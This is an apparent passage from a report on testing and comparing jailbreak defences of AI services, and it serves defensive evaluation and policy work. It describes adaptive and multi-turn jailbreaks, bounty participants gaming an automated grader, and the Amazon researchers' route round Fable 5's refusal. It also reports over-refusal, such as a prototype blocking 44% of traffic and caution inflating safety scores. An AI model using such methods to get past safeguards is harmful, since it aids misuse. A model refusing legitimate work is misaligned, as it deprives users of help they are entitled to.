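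Testing without multi-turn attacks can miss a serious weakness, as Conley and Chang's results for Gemini 3 Pro showed. The evaluator should choose each message in light of the previous replies, since a script written in advance leaves no way to exploit an unexpected answer.

Model-specific attacks are closest to prompt rotation, because the attacker keeps adjusting to one service. OpenAI first replayed old cyber jailbreaks against Astra with its safeguards on, then tried systematic variations of known attacks. Neither produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found further jailbreaks that replaying old attacks alone would have missed. These got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations against them.

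To compare several platforms, the evaluator should give the attacker the same budget on each. Otherwise, a platform may look weaker only because the attacker spent longer on it.

### Remove one layer at a time

The evaluator measures what each layer contributes by switching it off and repeating the attacks. This normally requires the developer's help. Anthropic ran its automated test on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers. The classifiers reduced the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, and the service needed 23.7% more compute to run them.

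The 4.4% is the residual of the whole stack. To isolate the classifiers' part, one can calculate their conditional miss rate, which is the share they miss among the attacks that get past the model:

success rate with classifiers / success rate without classifiers = 4.4% / 86% = 5.1%

So about one in 20 of the attacks that beat the model's refusal training also beat the classifiers. This assumes that every attack that succeeded with the classifiers would also have succeeded without them, which is reasonable because the classifiers only block text and don't alter the prompt. But the model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt can fail in one run and succeed in another. An evaluator can avoid this problem by saving the unguarded model's answers and running the classifiers on those.

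The conditional miss rate is useful because it doesn't require the layers to fail independently, but for the same reason it doesn't show whether they do. The model refused 14% of the prompts, and the published totals don't show how many of those the classifiers would have missed. The classifiers' miss rate on all the prompts could be anything from 4.4% to 18.4%, which would put φ between 0.09 and −0.85. The question hardly makes sense for the output classifier, because a refusal gives it no harmful answer to catch.

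The 5.1% also applies only to this model and these attacks. Suppose better refusal training halved the model's failure rate to 43%. If the classifiers still missed 5.1% of the attacks the model failed to refuse, 2.2% of all attacks would get past both defences. But if the model learned to refuse only attacks that the classifiers were already catching, that figure would stay at 4.4%.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the prototype's layers on a random tenth of the prompts from the first bounty, adding one layer at a time. The last column, calculated from their rounded results, gives the share of the remaining successful attacks that each new layer stopped.

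| Protection in place | Attack success rate | Stopped by the new layer |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | About 16% | – |
| Refusal training | About 14% | About 13% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% | About 86% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% | About 75% |

Refusal training looks weak here, but the participants wrote these prompts to get past the whole stack. Many changed the question's meaning to make it look harmless, which probably explains why even the helpful-only model seldom gave an answer that counted as harmful.

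The order of the layers also affects the results. Sharma and colleagues added the input classifier first, so any attack that both classifiers would have caught is counted towards the input classifier. To measure the overlap, they would also have needed to test the output classifier without the input classifier. If removing either layer makes little difference but removing both makes a large one, the two mostly stop the same attacks.

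Replaying old prompts after removing a layer can make that layer seem less important than it is, since the attacker wrote them with the layer in place. The evaluator should also give the attacker time to adapt to the remaining layers.

### Check the graders

Someone also has to check the grader that decides which attacks succeeded. In the first bounty, a language model compared each answer with a list of points drawn from a helpful-only model's answers. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as the average answer from the helpful-only model.

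Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants mainly exploited this grader. Some asked a more innocent question whose answer still earned points. Others obtained answers so long that they covered more of the list. Many high-scoring answers were therefore probably much less useful than their scores suggested. An evaluator should be suspicious if scores rise with length or if an expert finds little of use in answers that passed.

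An automated grader can also refuse to grade a submission. During the public demonstration, Anthropic's grader refused about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. The overall effect is small, but missing verdicts concentrated on one question can bias its result.

The grader should assess only what reached the user. In their tests on stored jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point while the model was writing. They acknowledge that this may underestimate attack success, because the user would already have received any harmful text that came before the flag.

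A subject expert who doesn't know which defence layers were active should review a sample of the grader's verdicts. The sample should include attacks that the grader counted as failures, because reviewing only the successes can reveal false alarms but not missed jailbreaks.

### Report the effort to break the service alongside over-refusal

A service that refuses everything can't be jailbroken, and the prototype in the first bounty was closer to this than its headline result suggests. It would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Sharma and colleagues had deliberately put robustness first, and they describe this refusal rate as impractically high. Their bounty showed that strong protection was possible, but not yet in a service people would want to use.

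A milder form of the same problem may affect GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the Astra family. It resists jailbreaks much better than earlier OpenAI models, but OpenAI cautions that some of its higher scores may come from refusing more requests in general, including legitimate ones.

The effort needed to break a service can be measured in hours, attempts or money, as in FAR.AI's cost figures. Test results should also include how much the attacker obtained, which a single success rate would hide. In the first bounty, nine reports had answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of a helpful-only model. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report had answers to more than five.

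### What Anthropic's second generation achieved

In the second generation's final design, the activation probe passed about 5.5% of traffic on to the separate classifier. For those exchanges, the service decides on a weighted sum of the two raw scores (logits):

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic puts the extra compute at roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

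Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three earlier designs. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The universal jailbreaks in the table got answers to all eight at that level. The table shows compute relative to the first design.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Compute | Refusals of real traffic |
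|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe with classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings in compute are large and well supported, but the evidence for better security is weaker. The final system had one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.019 per thousand for the first design. Because the final system's rate is based on one case, its 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.028 per thousand. If the two systems were equally secure, a result at least this favourable to the newer one would occur about 15% of the time.

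The tests also changed between systems. For the last two, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with grading criteria. Some of these changes should have made attacks easier to find, so the final system may be better than the raw comparison suggests. The size of the effect is unknown.

Time to discovery doesn't rise steadily either. The only universal jailbreak against the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find, whereas the final system's one high-risk vulnerability took 30. Thirty hours was still longer than the quickest discovery against any of the other systems. The participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system.

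The zeros in the table apply only to the bounty programme. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside it found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. A similar team might find one for the final system.

The size of the improvement in over-refusal depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% was an increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, whereas the 0.05% is the share of traffic the new system flagged in a month-long trial. Against the 0.073% that Anthropic measured for its own rebuilt version of the older design, the drop is about 32%. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one, so Anthropic accepted slightly more refusals for a system that needs much less compute.

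### Who has tested other assembled services

The best-known results for 2026 models come from testers with different relationships to the developer. OpenAI attacked Astra and had four private red-teaming organisations do the same. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a safeguarded version of Astra with BioTIER, a set of requests, some of which a model should refuse and others it should answer. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the cyber safeguards on the earlier GPT-5.5. The figure for Google's Gemini comes from Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, not from Google.

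| Service | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Old cyber jailbreaks failed; new ones obtained exploit help and led to mitigations |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four private organisations working with OpenAI | No jailbreak met the agreed criteria |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | Refused 82.9% of requests it should refuse; allowed 95.3% of harmless ones |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AI Security Institute | A universal jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber queries OpenAI supplied |
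| Gemini 3.1 Pro | FAR.AI | 249 of 1,500 prepared attacks were universal in at least one domain |

These results can't be used to rank the services. The private organisations looked for jailbreaks that covered forbidden tasks and left the model capable of doing them, and they may have found others that didn't meet both conditions. They were also told which stage had blocked each attempt, which made their test harder for a service to pass than one where testers have ordinary access.

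SecureBio's results show why a report should include both error rates. Astra was a clear improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused only 66.2% of the requests it should have refused. But Astra also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1% for Sol. Some of Astra's improvement may therefore come from greater caution about biology in general.

OpenAI trained Astra's refusals of biological requests separately from its classifiers to make the two less likely to fail together. This is a sensible precaution, but Knight and Leveson's programs were also developed separately and didn't fail independently. Testing the service with one layer removed at a time would give better evidence that the precaution had worked.

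The government tests suggest that safeguards are improving but can still be broken. Davies reported that some models now take far longer to jailbreak. However, the AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. How long experts took to break a service and how much they obtained are therefore more informative than the fact that they broke it.

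### Recommendations from attacks on assembled pipelines

In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) showed that attackers can defeat a whole pipeline of defences stage by stage. They built their test pipelines from open-weight models, which were probably much smaller than those in commercial services. However, they allowed their filters to block 15% of harmless requests, far more than a commercial service could tolerate.

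They recommend that a service respond in the same way, and take the same time, whichever layer blocks a request. They also recommend keeping filter models strictly separate from publicly available ones. They advise testing the complete pipeline with attacks designed for several layers, because success against ordinary attacks can give false confidence.

With uniform refusals, legitimate users don't learn why the service blocked them. But testing needn't be harder, because a developer can keep detailed logs and share them with trusted testers, as OpenAI did with the private organisations.

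### Choose the next layer

Developers should judge a new layer by what it catches among the cases that the present stack misses, not by its score when tested alone. If the residual is r and the new layer stops a share c of those remaining attacks, then

new residual = r × (1 − c)

Suppose a stack lets through 4% of attacks. Layer A stops 95% of attacks on its own but only 10% of those that get past the stack. Layer B stops 40% on its own but half of those that get past the stack. Adding A would lower the share of attacks that get through to 3.6%, while adding B would lower it to 2%. B is the better choice if the two cost the same and block equally many harmless requests.

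Over-refusal should be measured the same way, as the share of harmless requests that the present stack answers but the new layer would block. If B blocked an extra 1% and A an extra 0.1%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly block 10,000 with B and 1,000 with A. Preventing help with a biological weapon might justify the extra 9,000 blocks a day, but preventing rude jokes would not. Sometimes it is best to add nothing, as with most of the seven safeguards in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study.

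To estimate c, the evaluator needs enough attacks that get past the present stack. If there are only 20 and the new layer catches 10, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 27% to 73%. Universal jailbreaks are too rare on a well-defended service to provide a large enough sample, so the evaluator may have to collect individual harmful answers instead. The attacker should then try again with the new layer in place, because a catch rate measured on old attacks will probably be too high.

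Another option is to set a stricter threshold on an existing classifier, which needs no new model. A fair comparison therefore sets every option to the same over-refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues did this when comparing the addition of a probe to a classifier with the addition of a second, smaller classifier. The combination with the probe let fewer attacks through on about 7,000 stored jailbreak exchanges. But the probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific questions than the external classifiers did, so a service used mainly by scientists might reasonably choose another option.

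## Noticing rotation in use and sharing findings between developers

A filter that checks one prompt at a time can't distinguish a user's first question from the twentieth rewording of a question the service has already refused. The developer can see the difference in its records, which link each prompt to an account and to that account's earlier prompts.

### What one developer can see

The clearest sign of prompt rotation on a single platform is a refusal followed by several rewordings with the same aim. A developer may also find requests across several sessions that each look harmless but together cover most of a forbidden task. Sometimes several accounts that share details send similar requests, which suggests that one person or an organised group is using them.

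Account records are especially useful against automated attacks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a method the UK AI Security Institute developed in February 2026 that improves an attack using only the model's replies. This method has to send many related prompts, and the service refuses many of them. A single-prompt filter treats each prompt as a separate event, but a reviewer who looks at the whole account will find an unusual number of refusals.

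None of these signs proves bad intent. If a chatbot refuses to answer a nurse's question about overdoses, she will probably explain why she needs to know. A novelist who gets a refusal may try again with more of the plot.

The developer also can't see what a user tried on other platforms, and the platform that finally complies may have the least evidence. Suppose three services each refuse a user ten times, and a fourth gives a harmful answer to the first prompt it receives. The first three have thirty suspicious records between them, while the fourth has only one conversation, which may look ordinary. To link these records, the developers would have to compare data about individual users, which is far more intrusive than telling each other about a jailbreak.

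### Safeguards that use an account's history

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company aims to make jailbreaks of Fable 5 either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to use monitoring to detect and shut down successful ones quickly.

Some monitoring happens during a conversation, but many patterns become visible only later. In a delayed review, a person or a slower model can read the whole exchange and compare it with earlier sessions. The review can still prevent further answers, which helps if the user needs many answers to complete the task.

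Suspending an account does not stop the person behind it, and the suspension can come after they have finished, as in the GAO's tests. A developer that is unsure about a user can take a milder step, such as applying a stricter refusal policy, as OpenAI does for accounts it rates as high-risk.

Once reviewers have found a jailbreak on one account, the developer can retrain the classifier on it and on variations of it. This better protects the service against anyone who tries the same jailbreak, even from a new account that the developer can't link to the first. However, a classifier retrained in a hurry on a few examples may learn too broad a rule and block harmless work.

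Noticing rotation requires the developer to keep what people write. Anthropic concedes that its 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 "carries real costs for us with customers". Longer retention lets reviewers connect more events, but a leak would then expose more confidential code, medical questions and private conversations.

The other main problem is wrongly flagged users, who can be numerous even if the monitoring is accurate. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of a service's million users want forbidden help. If monitoring flags 90% of those and 0.1% of everyone else, it flags 90 malicious users and about 1,000 innocent ones, so about eleven in twelve flagged users are innocent. Many of these are likely to be security researchers, chemists and others whose work is close to forbidden subjects. Automatic suspension would therefore harm many innocent users, and a flag is better used to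 start a review.

People also need to know that a safeguard has affected them before they can appeal. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic withdrew covert limits on the model's capabilities after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Those limits weren't a response to individual accounts, but a hidden restriction on a flagged account would raise the same objection.

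### How a finding reaches other developers

Findings from bug bounties and similar programmes usually reach one developer. Anthropic, for example, takes reports of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service that companies use to receive reports from outside security researchers. A report helps Anthropic fix its own model, but a competitor whose model has the same weakness may not learn of it unless the researcher or Anthropic passes the finding on.

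Someone who tests several platforms can warn all the affected developers at once. Timm and colleagues privately gave the unredacted transcripts to the developers whose models they had jailbroken, but published only shortened examples.

Government institutes are also well placed to notice shared weaknesses, because they test models from several companies. The UK AI Security Institute examined the safeguards of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also tests models before release. An institute that finds a weakness in one model can look for it in the next, even if it must keep the first developer's details confidential.

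A useful report includes both the prompt and an explanation of how the jailbreak works, because a developer that only replays the original prompt may wrongly conclude that its own model is safe. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a standing process to reproduce each reported jailbreak, create variants and test them on models across the industry.

Sharing also has risks, because each additional recipient could leak the method and expose any platform that hasn't yet fixed the weakness. Disclosing the method privately first, and publishing it after the affected developers have had time to respond, reduces this risk but gives a slow developer a reason to delay.

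### The Fable 5 episode

In June 2026, a jailbreak report led the US government to restrict a commercial model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5 was the same model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, as with their 5.1 successors. Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, was calling Fable 5 from a script about once a minute and lost access at 9:59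 pm.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that officials had referred only to a trusted partner, which CNN learned was Amazon. CNAS also mentions reports from several other companies.

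Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security, read a copy of the report that Anthropic had given her. By her account, which Willison quotes, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws planted in it. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several steps and some manual work. Moussouris considers this normal defensive work and not a failure of the safeguards. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her.

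The government's complaint was partly about how Anthropic had responded. *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (ANI, 2026) reports that David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology advisory council, claimed that the company had refused to fix the jailbreak and that the controls were meant to make it do so. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Officials also objected that Anthropic had released Fable 5 before the government had set up a planned clearinghouse that could have approved it, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*.

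Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. This doesn't necessarily contradict Sacks, since officials may have described the problem orally and Anthropic may have thought it too minor to need a fix.

More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter urging the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models could find the same kinds of flaws and that the ban deprived defenders of a good tool. CyberScoop reported that Senator Warner questioned whether the order was really about national security, given the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

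On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve Fable 5". In a letter seen by Reuters, he said Anthropic had agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, and he reserved the right to bring the controls back (iTnews, *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*).

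Before the relaunch, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier handles other ways of getting the same help. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often, though Anthropic did not publish a rate. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws, so the change did little to keep those flaws from users. But it may prevent someone from using the technique to find flaws that only Fable 5 can detect.

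### How to rate a jailbreak's severity

The dispute was hard to settle because developers and governments had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. Anthropic compared the answers Amazon had obtained with what people could get from other models. In its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit demonstration.

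Those tests support Anthropic's view that the answers in the report were not especially dangerous. They are weaker evidence of what the same technique could have obtained from Fable 5 on harder code. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic itself or from Moussouris, whom Anthropic had given the report.

Anthropic also argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. Every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses, so a workable rule has to distinguish minor jailbreaks from serious ones.

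After the relaunch, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise this level, for instance if no quick fix exists, but can't lower it. CNAS has proposed four criteria of its own.

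| What the assessor asks | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the help it unlocks, given what is already available? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many tasks does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| Does it work in long conversations and when the model acts over many steps? | No separate criterion | Depth |
| How much effort does it take to turn into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | No separate criterion |
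| How easily can others obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

The missing criterion for depth could matter. CNAS, citing Anthropic's model card, reports that the UK AI Security Institute jailbroke Fable 5 in single-message conversations within hours and extended the method to longer tasks within days. Anthropic nevertheless said on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both can be true if the method worked on too few kinds of task to count as universal, but the progress from single messages to longer tasks would be clearer under CNAS's criteria.

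In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that adds no capability is automatically rated CJS-0, however easy it is to use. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June jailbreak would probably get this rating. A jailbreak's rating can also change over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. Before then, the jailbreak would have been severe, but today any scanner can detect the flaw, so the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0.

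This comparison makes sense for an attacker who can switch platforms, since a jailbreak adds little if another service gives the same help freely. But it makes one developer's rating depend on its competitors' safeguards. If two capable models have the same weakness, each developer could cite the other's model to justify rating its own jailbreak as minor, and neither would feel much pressure to fix the weakness. An assessor could avoid this by also asking what would happen if every developer left the weakness in place.

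It also matters who rates a jailbreak. A developer has an interest in a low score, and a government that wants to restrict a company may prefer a high one. A new scale alone doesn't solve this. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* describes an earlier scoring system, modelled on the one for software flaws, and the industry still had no consensus in June. An outside body that reproduces the jailbreak before rating it would be more credible than the developer or the government.

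### What is in force and what is only proposed

Few of these arrangements are binding. The table gives their status at the latest date shown.

| Arrangement | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne programme for Fable 5 | Lets outsiders report cyber jailbreaks to Anthropic | Launched summer 2026 |
| Testing by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | Gives government testers access before release | In use in June 2026, in partnership with developers |
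| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Lets developers offer powerful models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them | Signed; participation voluntary |
| Anthropic's agreement with the Commerce Department | Commits Anthropic to reporting malicious activity | Agreed June 2026; Commerce may reimpose controls |
| Federal vulnerability clearinghouse | Coordinates the checking and repair of software flaws | Launched by mid-July 2026 |
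| Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale | Rates cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4 | Early draft, summer 2026 |
| CNAS's incident process | Would have CAISI and the National Security Agency collect, test and rate jailbreaks | Proposed June 2026 |

Of these, only Anthropic's agreement includes an explicit threat of renewed restrictions, and it applies only to that company. Anthropic has also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. None of the arrangements in the table requires a developer to warn a competitor.

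### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published in July 2026, proposes a common minimum for all frontier models. It lists well-known types of jailbreak, and a model meets the standard if no known or easily found version of them can reliably get it to give usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Version 1.0 covers only attacks that don't adapt to the model's replies.

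Timm and colleagues regard a model's failure as more informative than a pass, because other developers already use publicly described defences that stop these attacks. They don't claim that a model that passes is secure. They recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals, and using independent input and output filters.

The main argument for a shared minimum standard is that it requires the weakest platforms to improve, and those are where a rotating attacker is most likely to succeed. It also allows comparison between companies. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, developers have usually compared a new model with their own previous one, which can show progress without showing whether the model is secure. Governments could require the standard when they buy AI services, or use it to decide which models need more testing.

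A standard of this kind might also have helped in June. Officials could have checked whether well-known attacks worked reliably on dangerous requests, which is a clearer test than whether somebody had found a jailbreak. Fable 5 withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks in mid-July, although it had the new classifier by then.

Meeting the standard could be expensive. FAR.AI itself attributes the best safeguards to more than a year of steady investment. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its cyber safeguards, which a small company could hardly do. Anthropic's second-generation classifiers showed that filters can be inexpensive to run, but developers still need staff to build and update them.

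Users may be worse off too, because the standard's definition concerns only harmful requests, and a developer could meet it by refusing many more harmless ones. After Fable 5's return, Moussouris criticised overly sensitive safeguards for blocking the people who repair software. A minimum for security would be fairer to users if it came with a limit on refusing harmless requests.

Publishing a list of attacks also lets developers train their models on those attacks without becoming much better at stopping others, and lets attackers concentrate on what the list leaves out. FAR.AI holds back some of its attacks and plans to revise the standard, which should help. Leaving out adaptive attacks is a bigger problem, because a person who rewords a prompt after every refusal is using one.

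The standard could also give every developer the same weaknesses. An attacker would then gain less from switching platforms, but could use a working jailbreak on the most capable model instead of settling for the weakest one. If one developer fixed a shared weakness, the others would still be exposed.

FAR.AI reduces this danger by specifying which attacks a model must withstand, so developers can meet the standard with different defences. But if they all train on the same published attacks, their models may still share weaknesses. Developers could limit this by collecting some training attacks themselves and by having outsiders test for weaknesses that several platforms share.

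A minimum standard for hosted services wouldn't cover models that people run on their own computers, and it wouldn't bind foreign developers unless their governments adopted it. According to iTnews, Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a non-profit, told reporters after the controls ended that it was unclear how the US government would treat equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards. If hosted services become harder to jailbreak, more attackers may turn to models the standard doesn't cover, provided those models are capable enough for what the attackers want to do.
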